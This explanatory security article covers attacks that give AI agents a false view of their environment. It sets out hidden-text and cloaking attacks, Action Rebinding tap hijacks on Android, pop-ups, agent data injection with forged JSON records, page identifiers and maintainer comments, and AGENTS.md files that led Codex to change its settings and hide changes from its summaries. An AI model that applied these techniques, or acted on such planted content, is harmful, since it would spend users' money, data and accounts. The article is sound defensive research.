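# Detecting attacks that show AI agents a false environment without running malicious code

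## How an agent's view of its environment can be falsified

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. To book a train or clear an inbox, for example, the agent reads web pages, opens files, presses buttons and calls other programs, usually through its user's accounts. The model receives information about this environment only as text and images that the software passes to it. Environmental deception is an attack that makes an agent act on a false picture of its interface, documents or tool results. If the false information affects which action the agent chooses, the agent can do the damage with permissions its user gave it, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the computer, alter the model or steal a password.

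How an agent forms its view of its environment is a better starting point for detecting these attacks than what the attacks are called. The literature has many names for them, such as clickjacking, indirect prompt injection and agent traps, and these overlap a good deal.

### The agent loop and its channels

Agents that operate a computer or a phone repeat a short cycle of observation, reasoning and action. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this cycle for agents on Android phones. At time $T_o$, the agent captures the state of the screen, $S(T_o)$, and makes an observation $O$ from it. The model combines $O$ with the task and its memory of earlier steps, $M$, to plan an action, $A = \mathrm{Plan}(O, M)$. At time $T_a$, the software delivers that action, such as a tap at certain coordinates, to whatever is on the screen by then. The time between $T_o$ and $T_a$ is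 the observation-to-action gap. The action is safe only if $S(T_o)$ and $S(T_a)$ are the same, and the agents in the study could not check this.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. It also sorts published attacks by the stage at which the failure shows. Of 78 papers, 54 had failures at reasoning, 41 at action selection and only 5 at observation (a paper can count more than once). The sample includes all kinds of attacks, but the pattern fits attacks that falsify an agent's view well, because the bad input arrives early and the first visible symptom is a plausible decision some steps later.

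What the model receives depends on the channel. Given a screenshot, the model works out where the buttons are and answers with coordinates. An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the screen's elements, made for assistive software such as screen readers, and it can include labels that don't appear in the screenshot. Many web agents instead use the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on a page, including hidden elements. Because a full DOM is long, the agent's software typically condenses it into a page summary that gives each link or field an identifier, and the model responds with the identifier of the one to click. Document text is what a converter extracts from a PDF, an email or a spreadsheet. A tool reply is the data that another program returns when the agent calls it. A mail program's reply, for example, mixes fields that the mail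 service fills in (the sender's address) with fields that any stranger can fill in (the subject and body).

Developers choose among these channels for practical reasons. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) noted that accessibility trees are poorly supported outside the browser and slow to process when several applications are running. They wrote that these problems pushed designers towards using screenshots alone, even though agents that also received text still performed better. Research on attacks covers the channels unevenly. In the 74 attack papers that Shahriar and colleagues could assign to an entry point, 56.8% of the attacks came through the conversation. They attribute this to convenience, because such tests need no tools or web pages. Attacks came through tool replies in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20 and retrieved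 documents in 17.

### Four places where the false view arises

An agent may receive content that a person looking at the same document would not see. For example, a scientific manuscript can contain a request for a good verdict in white text on a white background, which an AI reviewer receives but a human reviewer does not see. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites a 2025 analysis in which such text survived conversion from PDF and markedly inflated the models' recommendations. It also cites a 2025 test on 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in page elements changed the generated summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. Another technique, cloaking, serves different versions of a page to different visitors. Criminals have long used it to show security scanners a clean page. When cloaking is used against agents, the server guesses from the browser's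 characteristics and behaviour that the visitor is an agent, then sends it a page that looks the same as the one other visitors get but carries different content.

In other cases the data arrives unaltered, but the model misreads its structure. Suppose an agent fetches an email whose body contains lines laid out like the start of a second email, from a colleague of the user. The mail program treats those lines as body text, so a person reading the email there would see one message with some odd text in it. The model may take them for a separate message that the colleague really sent. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

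A screenshot can also be accurate when the agent captures it but out of date by the time the agent acts. For example, if a phone agent decides to tap the button that sends a message and a call comes in while the model is still working, the tap may answer the call instead. Qian and colleagues turned this kind of accident into an attack called Action Rebinding, in which an ordinary-looking notes app brings a shopping app to the front so that the tap meant to create a new note hits a purchase button.

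Finally, the source itself may be false. SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface* gives the example of an agent that has to pick a supplier and finds many pages of search results praising one company and casting doubt on its rivals. The software captures those pages faithfully, the model parses them correctly, and a person would read the same words. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) describes sites that add a field for a social security number to an otherwise legitimate-looking page. The agent works out what each element is for as it encounters it, often with little understanding of whether the site has a valid reason to ask. Comparing the agent's view with a person's view reveals neither trick, because the two views agree.

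Real attacks don't always fit just one of these descriptions. For the Microsoft study *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) built a blog page whose visible entry button sat exactly over a hidden element belonging to another site. They asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. It clicked the only button it could see, which submitted a simulated payment in the user's logged-in session. OpenAI has since added mitigations. Jones and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between looking and clicking. Yet in the set-up they describe, the hidden element was in place from the start, so a detector that watches for changes on the screen would have found none. Checking which element was about to receive the click would have caught the attack.

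### False data and injected instructions

An agent given false data keeps working on its user's task but gets it wrong, because some name, price, button or file is not what it appears to be. Most work on agent security has concerned a different problem, instruction injection, in which the model follows text planted in outside content as if it were an order from its user. For example, an email tells the assistant to forward confidential messages, and the model drops the user's task and forwards them. A rough way to distinguish the two is to imagine removing every sentence in the outside content that addresses the agent or demands something of it. If the agent would still do the harmful thing, the cause is false data.

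Agent data injection and instruction injection overlap. Choi and colleagues class both as indirect prompt injection, because in both the attacker writes only to outside content that the agent later fetches. Both can also be hidden in the same places, so an invisible line on a page can hold a command or a wrong bank account number. Many attacks use both at once. For example, a fake system notice with a button to press is both an instruction and false data, because the system never issued it.

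Operating systems use Data Execution Prevention to let a region of memory hold data or run as code, but not both. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that agents have no equivalent, because their context mixes data and instructions in ordinary language, current models cannot reliably tell them apart, and existing injection filters are not a reliable boundary. Even a perfect boundary would only keep the model from obeying instructions in a stranger's email. It would not stop a forged sender's name from deceiving the model, because the name is data rather than an instruction.

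### What "without malicious code" means

The attacker in these studies is weak by the usual standards. Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who can write web content, files, interface elements and the text that tools return, but cannot alter the agent's platform or the model's weights. Qian and colleagues assume an attacker with an app on the phone that asks for no dangerous permissions and carries no malicious payload. Such a page, comment or app may well contain code, as nearly every web page does, but the agent, rather than that code, performs the harmful action. This makes the agent a "confused deputy", the old security term for a program with authority that another party tricks into misusing it.

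It is not always clear whether an attack runs malicious code. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a July finding by the firm Manifold Security about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for a user's click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's mail, but it did not check that the click was real. Any other browser extension could forge one with six lines of code. That code is hostile in purpose, but it only imitates a click, and the assistant itself then reads the mail.

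Some attacks begin without malicious code but end by running it. Choi and colleagues posted a comment on a software project under the forged name of one of its maintainers, and coding agents that trusted the name ran a harmful command. In another of the Microsoft cases, a forum post led Operator through a series of ordinary steps, such as installing a web-based text editor and saving files, that ended with the attacker's code running inside the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it works. A scanner may be able to detect the last step of such an attack, but by then the agent has already been deceived, and the command comes from a legitimate program using its legitimate permissions.

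### Three weaknesses in the design of agents

Shahriar and colleagues trace attacks through the interface to three properties of current agents, and they credit the list to Jones and colleagues.

The first is the lack of input provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it. Screenshots, page structure, downloaded files and tool replies all enter the same context without this record, so the model cannot reliably tell a user's words from a stranger's. One attack in the survey needed only a doctored desktop wallpaper, which the agent happened to capture while doing an unrelated task.

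Agents also plan from a snapshot of the interface, and nothing confirms at the moment of the click that the control still exists or does what its label suggests. Both the payment case and Action Rebinding depend on this missing check, although the label was false all along in the payment case, while the whole application changed in Action Rebinding.

Unconstrained delegation makes the other two damaging. The agent inherits its user's entire session, with access to payments and accounts, and doesn't have to log in again before a sensitive step. Jones and colleagues worded this item more broadly, as insufficient control over the agent's memory and delegation, but the survey's version leaves out memory.

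The Microsoft work consists of case studies on Operator and reports no success rates. The Microsoft researchers say the same classes of failure recurred in a range of internal deployments, but they keep the details confidential, so outsiders can't check how general the finding was in 2025. Later tests on other makers' products are consistent with the diagnosis. Qian and colleagues found that six Android agents also lacked the link between screen and tap, and Choi and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google failed to separate trusted from untrusted data.

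### The AI Agent Traps taxonomy

Franklin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, give the broadest overview of the field. They define an agent trap as content placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an agent that visits it, and they sort traps by the part of the agent they target. The last column of the table below relates their classes to the kinds of false view described above.

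| Class of trap | Target | Examples | Relation to a false view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hidden page text, cloaking, instructions encoded in image data | Content that a person does not see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording; harmful requests framed as tests or teaching | Mostly a false or slanted source |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Fabricated documents in a knowledge base, planted memories, corrupted worked examples | A false source that can persist across sessions |
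| Behavioural control | Action | Embedded jailbreaks, orders to send out private data or to start attacker-controlled sub-agents | Mostly instruction injection |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Signals that set many agents on one resource at once, fake identities | A false source aimed at many agents |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Summaries that invite approval, floods of requests that tire the reviewer | A false view passed on to a person |

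The evidence is stronger for some classes than for others. The paper calls systemic and human-in-the-loop traps more theoretical, and it calls one systemic variety "more hypothetical". In that variety, an attacker scatters harmless-looking fragments for several agents to reassemble. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing on social media that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper's more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

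The taxonomy groups attacks by target, meaning what the attacker is after, but choosing a detector depends on where the false information entered the agent's view. The table of traps has no entry for a screen that changes between observation and action, and it covers the misreading of structured data only partly, in a category for commands masked by formatting syntax. Someone who used the six classes as a checklist for a product would probably leave both out.

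### The pop-up study of 2025

In an early and much-cited study, Zhang and colleagues inserted pop-ups into two standard test environments for agents, OSWorld (simulated desktop work) and VisualWebArena (simulated websites). They tested five models from 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena. The average attack success rate was 86%, and the share of tasks completed fell by 47% in relative terms. Averaged over the published results, completion fell from about 35% to about 18%.

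The 86% attack success rate that Zhang and colleagues report is the share of steps with a pop-up on display at which the agent clicked it. The term usually means the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A click had no further effect, so an agent could click pop-ups most of the time and still finish a short task. The attacker in the main experiment also knew what the user had asked for and worded the pop-up to match. When the attacker had to guess the task from the screen, the average dropped to 33.3% on the two models used for that comparison.

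The attack's success depended on how the agent received the screen's contents. Zhang and colleagues replaced the matching text with a fake virus warning and ran GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop tasks. It still clicked the pop-up at 90.0% of steps when given only screenshots, compared with 58.3% when given a tagged screenshot and an accessibility tree. They guess that safety training on text helped once the warning also reached the model as text. Telling the agent in its standing instructions to ignore pop-ups barely helped.

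These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents on sale today, but the experiment's design is still relevant. The pop-ups were in plain sight, and an experienced person would have recognised and dismissed them. Earlier attacks had mostly tried to stay invisible to people, but Zhang and colleagues argued that invisibility hardly matters when an agent works with little or no supervision.

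### Prevention, detection during a run and detection afterwards

A product that claims to protect agents from deception may do any of three different jobs. One is prevention, which makes a false view less likely to form, or less harmful if it does. Developers can train the model on adversarial examples, screen sources before their content reaches the model, or withhold permissions that the task doesn't require. If prevention works, the attack has no effect and may go unnoticed. A filter that strips hidden text from pages counts as prevention, unless it also reports what it stripped.

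Detection during a run relies on a check outside the model's own judgement, which examines the observation, the planned action or the agent's behaviour and raises an alarm if it finds a problem. Franklin and colleagues list content scanners, which look for suspicious discrepancies in material the agent takes in, and output monitors, which flag sudden shifts in what the agent does and can suspend it. Much of their value depends on timing, since an alarm raised even ten seconds after a payment is too late to stop it and leaves the user to claim a refund. Shahriar and colleagues found that most published defences still act before the model starts computing, and that only a minority monitor afterwards.

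After an attack, an investigator can detect it using an audit record, a log kept outside the model of what the agent was shown, what it did and what happened. Detection at this stage can't undo the action, but it may be the only option left, because some traps take effect long after the agent encounters them. Franklin and colleagues expect that tracing a bad output back to the content that caused it will be hard. Ordinary logs make this harder. In the payment case, the downstream records showed a click in a valid session that nobody could have told apart from the user's own, and they held no copy of the page as Operator had seen it.

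## Why malware scanners and permission checks find nothing

Much of the security software that organisations already run is either signature-based or permission-based. Signature-based tools compare files, traffic or text with known malicious patterns. Permission-based tools check whether a program or agent has the right to perform an action. Both are built on the assumption that an attacker must bring a hostile program onto the machine or try to reach something off limits, but an attacker who falsifies what an agent sees may do neither.

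### What each tool inspects

The simplest scanners compare a file's fingerprint, or sequences of bytes within it, against a list of known malware. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and an attacker sends one with a false account number. The number has the right length and format but doesn't belong to the supplier. Nothing in the file shows that, so no pattern can separate this invoice from a genuine one. The scanner's vendor could add the number to its list once somebody reported it, but the attacker would then use another.

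Operating systems also check programs from the internet. Help Net Security's *Researchers unearth MotW bypass technique used by threat actors for years* (2024) describes two such checks in Windows, both of which apply when a program is about to run. SmartScreen looks for the Mark of the Web, a marker that Windows attaches to downloaded files. It blocks marked programs that aren't on a list of well-known ones, unless the user chooses to run them anyway. The newer Smart App Control queries a Microsoft service and lets an unknown program run only if it has a valid code signature. Attackers get around both checks, for example by signing their malware. An attacker who wants to deceive an agent doesn't need to, because the agent only reads the web page or document, which doesn't trigger either check.

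Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and looks for calls to sensitive functions, such as reading contacts or sending texts. Behavioural analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and records what it does. If a shop page showed a false price, static analysis would find only code that displays a number. Behavioural analysis would record only the page displaying that number, because the sandbox has no agent to buy something based on the false price.

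An attacker could make the sandbox even less useful. In their discussion, Qian and colleagues suggest that a hostile app could recognise an agent by its unnaturally regular taps, or by a phone that lies perfectly still, and behave normally when it detects no agent. They report no test of this.

Endpoint monitoring software records which processes start on a computer, which files they change and where they connect. Its logs can show that an agent was involved. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) covers a case in which researchers recorded the chain of parent processes behind each install and traced it to coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents treat vendors' documentation as ground truth. But the chain of processes looks the same whether the documentation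 was right or wrong. An agent that clicks a button in an open browser may start no new process, which leaves little to log except another connection to a site the user already visits.

### How Action Rebinding works

Qian and colleagues directly tested the claim that scanners find nothing. In their attack, Action Rebinding, a notes app brings a shopping app to the front just before the agent's tap arrives. The study dates from January 2026, and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security has accepted it for 2026.

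The attacker controls one app on the phone. The app has no permission to send texts or read contacts, and it can't see the agent's prompts or network traffic. It can draw its own window and open screens in other apps through intents, Android's standard messages for this purpose. Beforehand, the attacker studies a similar phone to learn where the sensitive button is in the target app and how long a particular agent usually takes to act.

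The attack begins when the user gives the agent a task in the attacker's app, such as writing a note. The agent opens the app, waits briefly for the screen to settle and takes a screenshot. At that moment the app shows a harmless button that fits the task, placed where the target's button will later be. While the model works out its next step, the app opens the target. The agent then taps the planned coordinates, and Android delivers the tap to whatever is there.

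The agent reads the screen correctly and chooses a sensible action for what is on it. In this basic form of the attack, the screen contains no suspicious text, whereas the pop-ups in the 2025 study at least showed the model something odd.

Many of the attacker's goals take more than one tap, and two ordinary behaviors make these longer attacks possible. Android preserves an app's screen when another app comes forward, so a half-finished operation stays as it is until the attacker returns to it. Agents also try to recover from errors, so an agent that finds itself in an unexpected app usually goes back to the app it was working in, which sets up the next redirected tap. Some agents look for a back button instead of reopening the app. For these, the attacker's app posts a notification over the place where that button usually sits, and tapping the notification brings the attacker's app forward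 again.

### Results on six agents

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents: Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun, mobile-use, AppAgent, mobiagent and AutoGLM. They used qwen3-vl-plus for agents that allowed a choice of model, and ran AutoGLM on its own model, AutoGLM-Phone-9B-Multilingual. The 15 attack tasks included sending a text, installing an app, granting access to the photo album, deleting files and buying something online.

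Single-step hijacks succeeded 100% of the time on all six agents, although the paper doesn't give the number of trials. This success rate measures whether the redirected tap landed, which isn't always enough for the attacker. For instance, uninstalling an app takes one redirected tap followed by a confirmation, and AutoGLM failed that task.

The average observation-to-action gap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. It was stable from trial to trial, so an attacker can time the switch in advance. Faster models would shorten the gap, but some gap will remain as long as a model has to compute between the screenshot and the tap.

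Android shows a confirmation dialog before many sensitive operations, which gives an agent that reads it a chance to notice that something is wrong. To test this, Qian and colleagues led each of six agents to a dialog asking whether to delete all selected files, 10 times after an unrelated screen and 10 times after one that justified the deletion by claiming that cached files had used up the available space. In total, the agents confirmed the deletion in 1 of 60 trials after the unrelated screen and in 34 of 60 after the screen that gave a reason.

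| Agent | Average gap, by task (seconds) | Attack tasks achieved, of 15 | Dialogs passed, unrelated pretext | Dialogs passed, matching pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96 to 15.43 | 15 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 10.95 to 11.98 | 15 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 9.90 to 11.19 | 14 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| AppAgent | not reported | 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| mobiagent | 5.50 to 5.58 | 13 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
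| AutoGLM | 4.18 to 5.18 | 13 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 0% to 100% with the matching pretext, but that is true only of AutoGLM. With 10 trials per cell, the differences between agents are rough, but the overall jump from 1 to 34 is too large to be noise. The jump also means that a confirmation dialog works quite well against a crude attack but poorly against one with a plausible story. A defender could check the story against the phone's own storage figures, which would contradict it.

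Longer attacks were less reliable than single taps. In tests with eight different decoy screens, five agents took the action the decoy was designed to prompt in 87.5% to 100% of trials. Three of the five then always returned to the attacker's app, while mobile-use and AutoGLM did so only 45.7% of the time. The test didn't include AppAgent, which picks its targets from a structured description of the screen. That description doesn't contain notifications, so the notification trick fails on AppAgent. This protection is accidental, and AppAgent was still vulnerable to single-step hijacks.

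These results all come from open-source agents, most of them running on one model. Qian and colleagues didn't test the assistants that phone makers build into their own systems. Those assistants can use privileged functions that other agents lack.

### What the scanners reported

Qian and colleagues made the attack app by adding their own logic to a randomly selected open-source app. They submitted it to four analysis services and counted only findings that came from the added code. None of the 67 engines on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged it. These results are probably not independent evidence, because such services tend to run many of the same commercial engines. Hybrid Analysis labelled the app clean but noted its SMS intent, the request to open the messaging app, as suspicious. MobSF, which lists risks in an app's code and settings, rated the SMS intent as low risk and the app's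 request to post notifications as dangerous.

The scanners did detect some signals, but many honest apps produce the same ones. A notes app has good reason to post reminders, and it may well offer to send a note as a text message. A rule that blocked every app with these two features would mostly block honest apps, and a reviewer who examined each one would find nothing in the code that distinguishes the hostile app.

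The attacker can also avoid both signals. The SMS intent appears only when the target is the messaging app, and Qian and colleagues point out that the attacker can target a third-party app instead. The notification permission matters only for some of the longer attacks. MobSF's label for it seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that the app needs no dangerous permissions, but the single-step hijack can work without notifications. An app that redirects one tap to a shopping app might therefore show neither signal.

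These signals are useful to a detection team only as context. An app opening another app is unremarkable, but it is much stranger if this happens repeatedly in the few seconds between an agent's screenshot and the agent's tap. A scanner that examines only the app file cannot detect when, or whether, an agent is looking at the screen.

### Who asks and who holds the right

Permission checks fail for a different reason. In the hijack that sends a text message, every step is allowed. The attacker's app has Android open the messaging app, which any app may do. The agent injects a tap, which it may do because the user gave it control of the screen. The messaging app then sends the text, as it is designed to. The attacker's app never needs permission to send texts. The only fault is that the agent meant its tap for a different app, and no rule covers that.

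Qian and colleagues call this the decoupling of intent from capability. The attacker's app supplies the intent, and the agent and the target app supply the capability. Android's permission system separates the two so that an app can't use a capability it has no right to, but the agent reconnects them. The attacker also benefits from requesting fewer permissions, because each one must appear in the app's declared list, where a scanner can find it.

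The separation can end if the agent turns on an accessibility service for the attacker's app, which lets the app read and operate the screen. Android deliberately makes this tedious by requiring users to go through several menus. Qian and colleagues found that once the attacker's app had opened the right settings page, agents often completed the remaining steps without further prompting, apparently because they thought the steps were necessary for the app to work. The app then holds a powerful permission, granted through the proper menus. Device-management software that reports newly granted accessibility services could detect this afterwards, so this is one of the few cases here where an ordinary permission tool could help.

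Restricting the agent to a short list of apps, a natural defense, helped the attacker in the Android tests. When an unlisted app came to the front, the restricted agent treated it as an error and took the shortest way back to the attacker's app, often by relaunching it directly. The agent spent less effort working out what had happened, and the attacker could start the next round more reliably. Qian and colleagues describe this from the agents' logs and give no success rates with and without the restriction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

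I would be wary of concluding from this that app lists are useless.

The restriction in these tests seems to have depended on the agent's own reasoning, since the agent knew which apps were on its list and tried to return to them. If the surrounding software enforced the list by checking which app was in front at the moment of each tap, it would block taps in unlisted apps but still let through a hijack aimed at a listed one.

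### A text file that led to real malware

A case from October 2026 is a borderline example of this kind of attack. Forever Security, a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents, found a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers put a file of that name in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project. This one read like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet published the firm's original report, *Markdown Is the New Executable*, on 22 October. The firm says it stopped the agent before any code ran (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*).

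The file got past the operating system's checks because it was plain text. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that the system won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but that text files don't have this protection. A website can also save a file to Downloads without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this with a harmless file. How the customer's file arrived is still unknown, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser downloaded it from a compromised site.

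Weizman and Samet then tried the file themselves. According to Help Net Security, Codex follows such a file only in trusted folders, but a single earlier session in Downloads is enough to make that folder trusted. When given any task there, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other folders also run the attacker's command.

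The researchers found Anthropic's Claude Code much harder to fool and wrote a different file for it. The file presented a small settings change as a company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests and the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. This worked about 50% of the time. With a captured token, they took over the account without running any code. Neither Help Net Security nor Clubic gives model versions or the number of attempts, and the percentages come from a firm with a product to sell, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

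The Codex file counts as instruction injection because it would be harmless without the sentences that tell the agent what to do. The attack also ended in real malware, which a signature-based tool could match. Detection still depended on timing, because the campaign behind function-color went unnoticed for about two years before someone documented it. The Claude Code version comes closer to environmental deception, since it relies on a false statement about what a server is, and the account theft involves no malware. It does leave a new server address in a settings file, which a monitoring tool can detect if it has a list of the addresses that belong there.

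Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instructions file in its folder is doing its job. That seems too generous to the companies, since an agent's maker could refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder, however often the user has worked there. This has some practical importance because about half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes.

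A scan can also miss malware that is downloaded only after the scan. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team that used a code repository with no obvious malicious payload. While following the routine setup steps, Claude Code fetched a payload from the internet's domain name system and ran it, which gave the researchers remote control of the developer's machine. A scan of the repository beforehand would have had little to find, but endpoint software might have noticed the remote connection.

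### The missing entry in MITRE's catalogue

Security teams often build detection rules from public catalogues of attack techniques. The non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and D3FEND, a catalogue of defences. D3FEND links defences to attacks through artifacts, which are things an attack touches and a tool can watch, such as files, processes or network connections.

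MITRE ATLAS has a technique called AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), in which deceptive web content baits an agent into clicking buttons, copying code or visiting particular pages. As of 25 August 2026, the technique's D3FEND page invited readers to contribute artifacts but listed none, so it showed no inferred defences.

Perhaps nobody has filled in the entry yet. The definition includes attacks that end with the agent running malicious code, and the usual artifacts would fit those. It is harder to name an artifact for a page that only gets an agent to press the wrong button. The best candidate is probably the page as the agent received it, but most organisations don't keep a copy. Action Rebinding falls outside the definition because it needs no deceptive web content, so a product that claims full coverage of the ATLAS techniques could miss it.

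### What scanners and permissions still do well

The older tools are still worth running. Many attacks on agents end in malware, and a scanner that recognises the package or program can stop them at the last step, even if the agent has been deceived. Forever's software blocked function-color this way, and the researchers called that part routine. A scanner also takes few resources to keep running, and it catches the many attacks that don't involve agents.

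Endpoint tools can also protect the files that agents trust. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team built a malicious code library that recognised when it was running in Codex's environment and wrote its own AGENTS.md there. The file made Codex insert a five-minute delay into programs and leave the change out of its summaries. NVIDIA recommends using endpoint tools to protect the integrity of such files and monitoring them for unexpected changes. Neither measure requires interpreting the text, because a file that a developer wrote earlier shouldn't change while a library is being installed. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk of a compromised library, which is fair, since the attacker was already running code.

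Permissions limit how much a deceived agent can do. The attacker in the Android study used the agent only because Android's sandbox and permissions had blocked a direct attack. An agent that can't make payments can't be tricked into making a fraudulent one, and an agent logged in to a single account puts only that account at risk. A security team can therefore limit the damage by reviewing the agent's own permissions. If it examines only the apps and files around the agent, it will find nothing harmful, just as VirusTotal found nothing harmful in the notes app.

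## Why text filters, guard models and approval prompts miss false data

Agent developers have added safeguards that ordinary security software lacks. Text filters scan the content an agent fetches, guard models check its planned actions, and approval prompts ask the user before a risky step. Most of these safeguards look for instruction injection. For example, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) counts text in a tool reply as an injection if it contains a request to the agent for something the user didn't ask for. A forged sender name contains no request, so it falls outside that definition.

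Agent data injection, in which the model mistakes planted text for trusted data, exploits this gap. Choi and colleagues published the attack in July 2026 and tested it against the main kinds of safeguard.

### Trusted and untrusted data

The attacker only has to post outside content, such as a review or a comment, but must also know how the agent lays out its data. That is easy to learn when the layout comes from open-source code or from a program the attacker can run and inspect. When the layout existed only on a company's servers, the researchers had to coax the model into revealing it. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked against GPT, Claude and Gemini, with varying effort.

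Choi and colleagues divide the agent's data, $D = (D_T, D_U)$, into trusted data $D_T$, which the tool or the agent itself generates, and untrusted data $D_U$, which outsiders can control. When a mail program returns an email, the sender's address belongs to $D_T$, and the subject and body belong to $D_U$. "Trusted" describes where a value came from and doesn't guarantee that it is true.

The attacker adds some data, $D_A$, to the untrusted part, which the paper writes as $D_U \| D_A$. If $I$ stands for the instructions from the developer and the user, the attack succeeds when

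$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

The left side is the model's output on what the agent actually received. The right side is what its output would be if the tool itself had supplied $D_A$. The sign between them means the two outputs are almost the same, so the model has treated the planted text as the tool's own. For instruction injection, the right side would be $LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$, because the model treats the planted text as part of its instructions.

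In the first formula $I$ stays the same, so a check for disobedience has nothing to find.

### Why inexact punctuation is enough

Trusted and untrusted data reach the model in one stream of text, separated only by punctuation that programmers call delimiters. JSON, a common format for tool replies, uses quotation marks and braces. A page summary may use line breaks and bracketed identifiers.

Ordinary software reads delimiters with a parser, which follows fixed rules. Older attacks such as SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query, work only if the attacker supplies exactly the character the parser expects. Software can therefore defend against them by escaping that character in outside text, which means marking it so that the parser treats it as plain text. A language model infers structure from what the text resembles instead of applying fixed rules, so an attack can work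 with text that looks only roughly like the start of a new email.

In tests on GPT-5.2, forged JSON records succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, even though any parser would have read those marks as plain text. Other substitutes, including a dollar sign, succeeded between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time. Exactness mattered more on web pages, where the real delimiters worked every time and substitutes worked in 20.0% to 53.3% of attempts. But web agents don't escape these delimiters, so an attacker can use the real ones.

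Whether the fake data formed a complete record mattered more than its punctuation. Across six models, complete fake JSON records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fake fields that didn't form a valid record.

Research on a related mistake suggests why models read this way. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied how models keep track of who wrote each message. The software separates messages with special markers that outside text can't contain, so a model could identify the writer by looking back to the last genuine marker. Instead, the models relied on a mixture of cues, including writing style and text that resembled a marker. All these cues give the right answer in ordinary training conversations, so training doesn't push the model towards the reliable one. *Prompt Injection as Role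 Confusion* (2026) similarly found that models follow style when it conflicts with the markers.

These studies concern whole messages rather than the fields inside one. Within a single tool reply, the model probably has even fewer cues, because the sender's name and the body are in the same message with no special marker between them.

### A borrowed button, a forged author and an invented check

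Choi and colleagues built three main attacks on products that people already use.

The first attack targets web agents that read a page summary. The agent's software keeps a private map from the identifiers in the summary to the real elements on the page. The attacker posts a product review containing a line formatted like another entry in the summary. The line describes a button for reading more of the review but carries the identifier of the shop's purchase button. When the user asks the agent to summarize the reviews, the model replies with that identifier to open the rest of this one. The software looks it up in the map, which the attacker hasn't touched, and clicks the purchase button.

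The attack worked on Claude for Chrome, the open-source Nanobrowser, and Google's Antigravity, a coding agent that can also browse. All three number the elements in order, so the attacker can predict the identifier. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which uses random identifiers.

A developer who wants help with an error might tell the agent to apply only a fix that a maintainer recommended. Coding agents generally respect this and refuse to run a command from an unknown account. An attacker can get around this precaution by posting a comment whose text includes what looks like a second comment, with a maintainer's forged name and role. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the forged comment. The attack worked with both official GitHub tools that the agents used to fetch comments.

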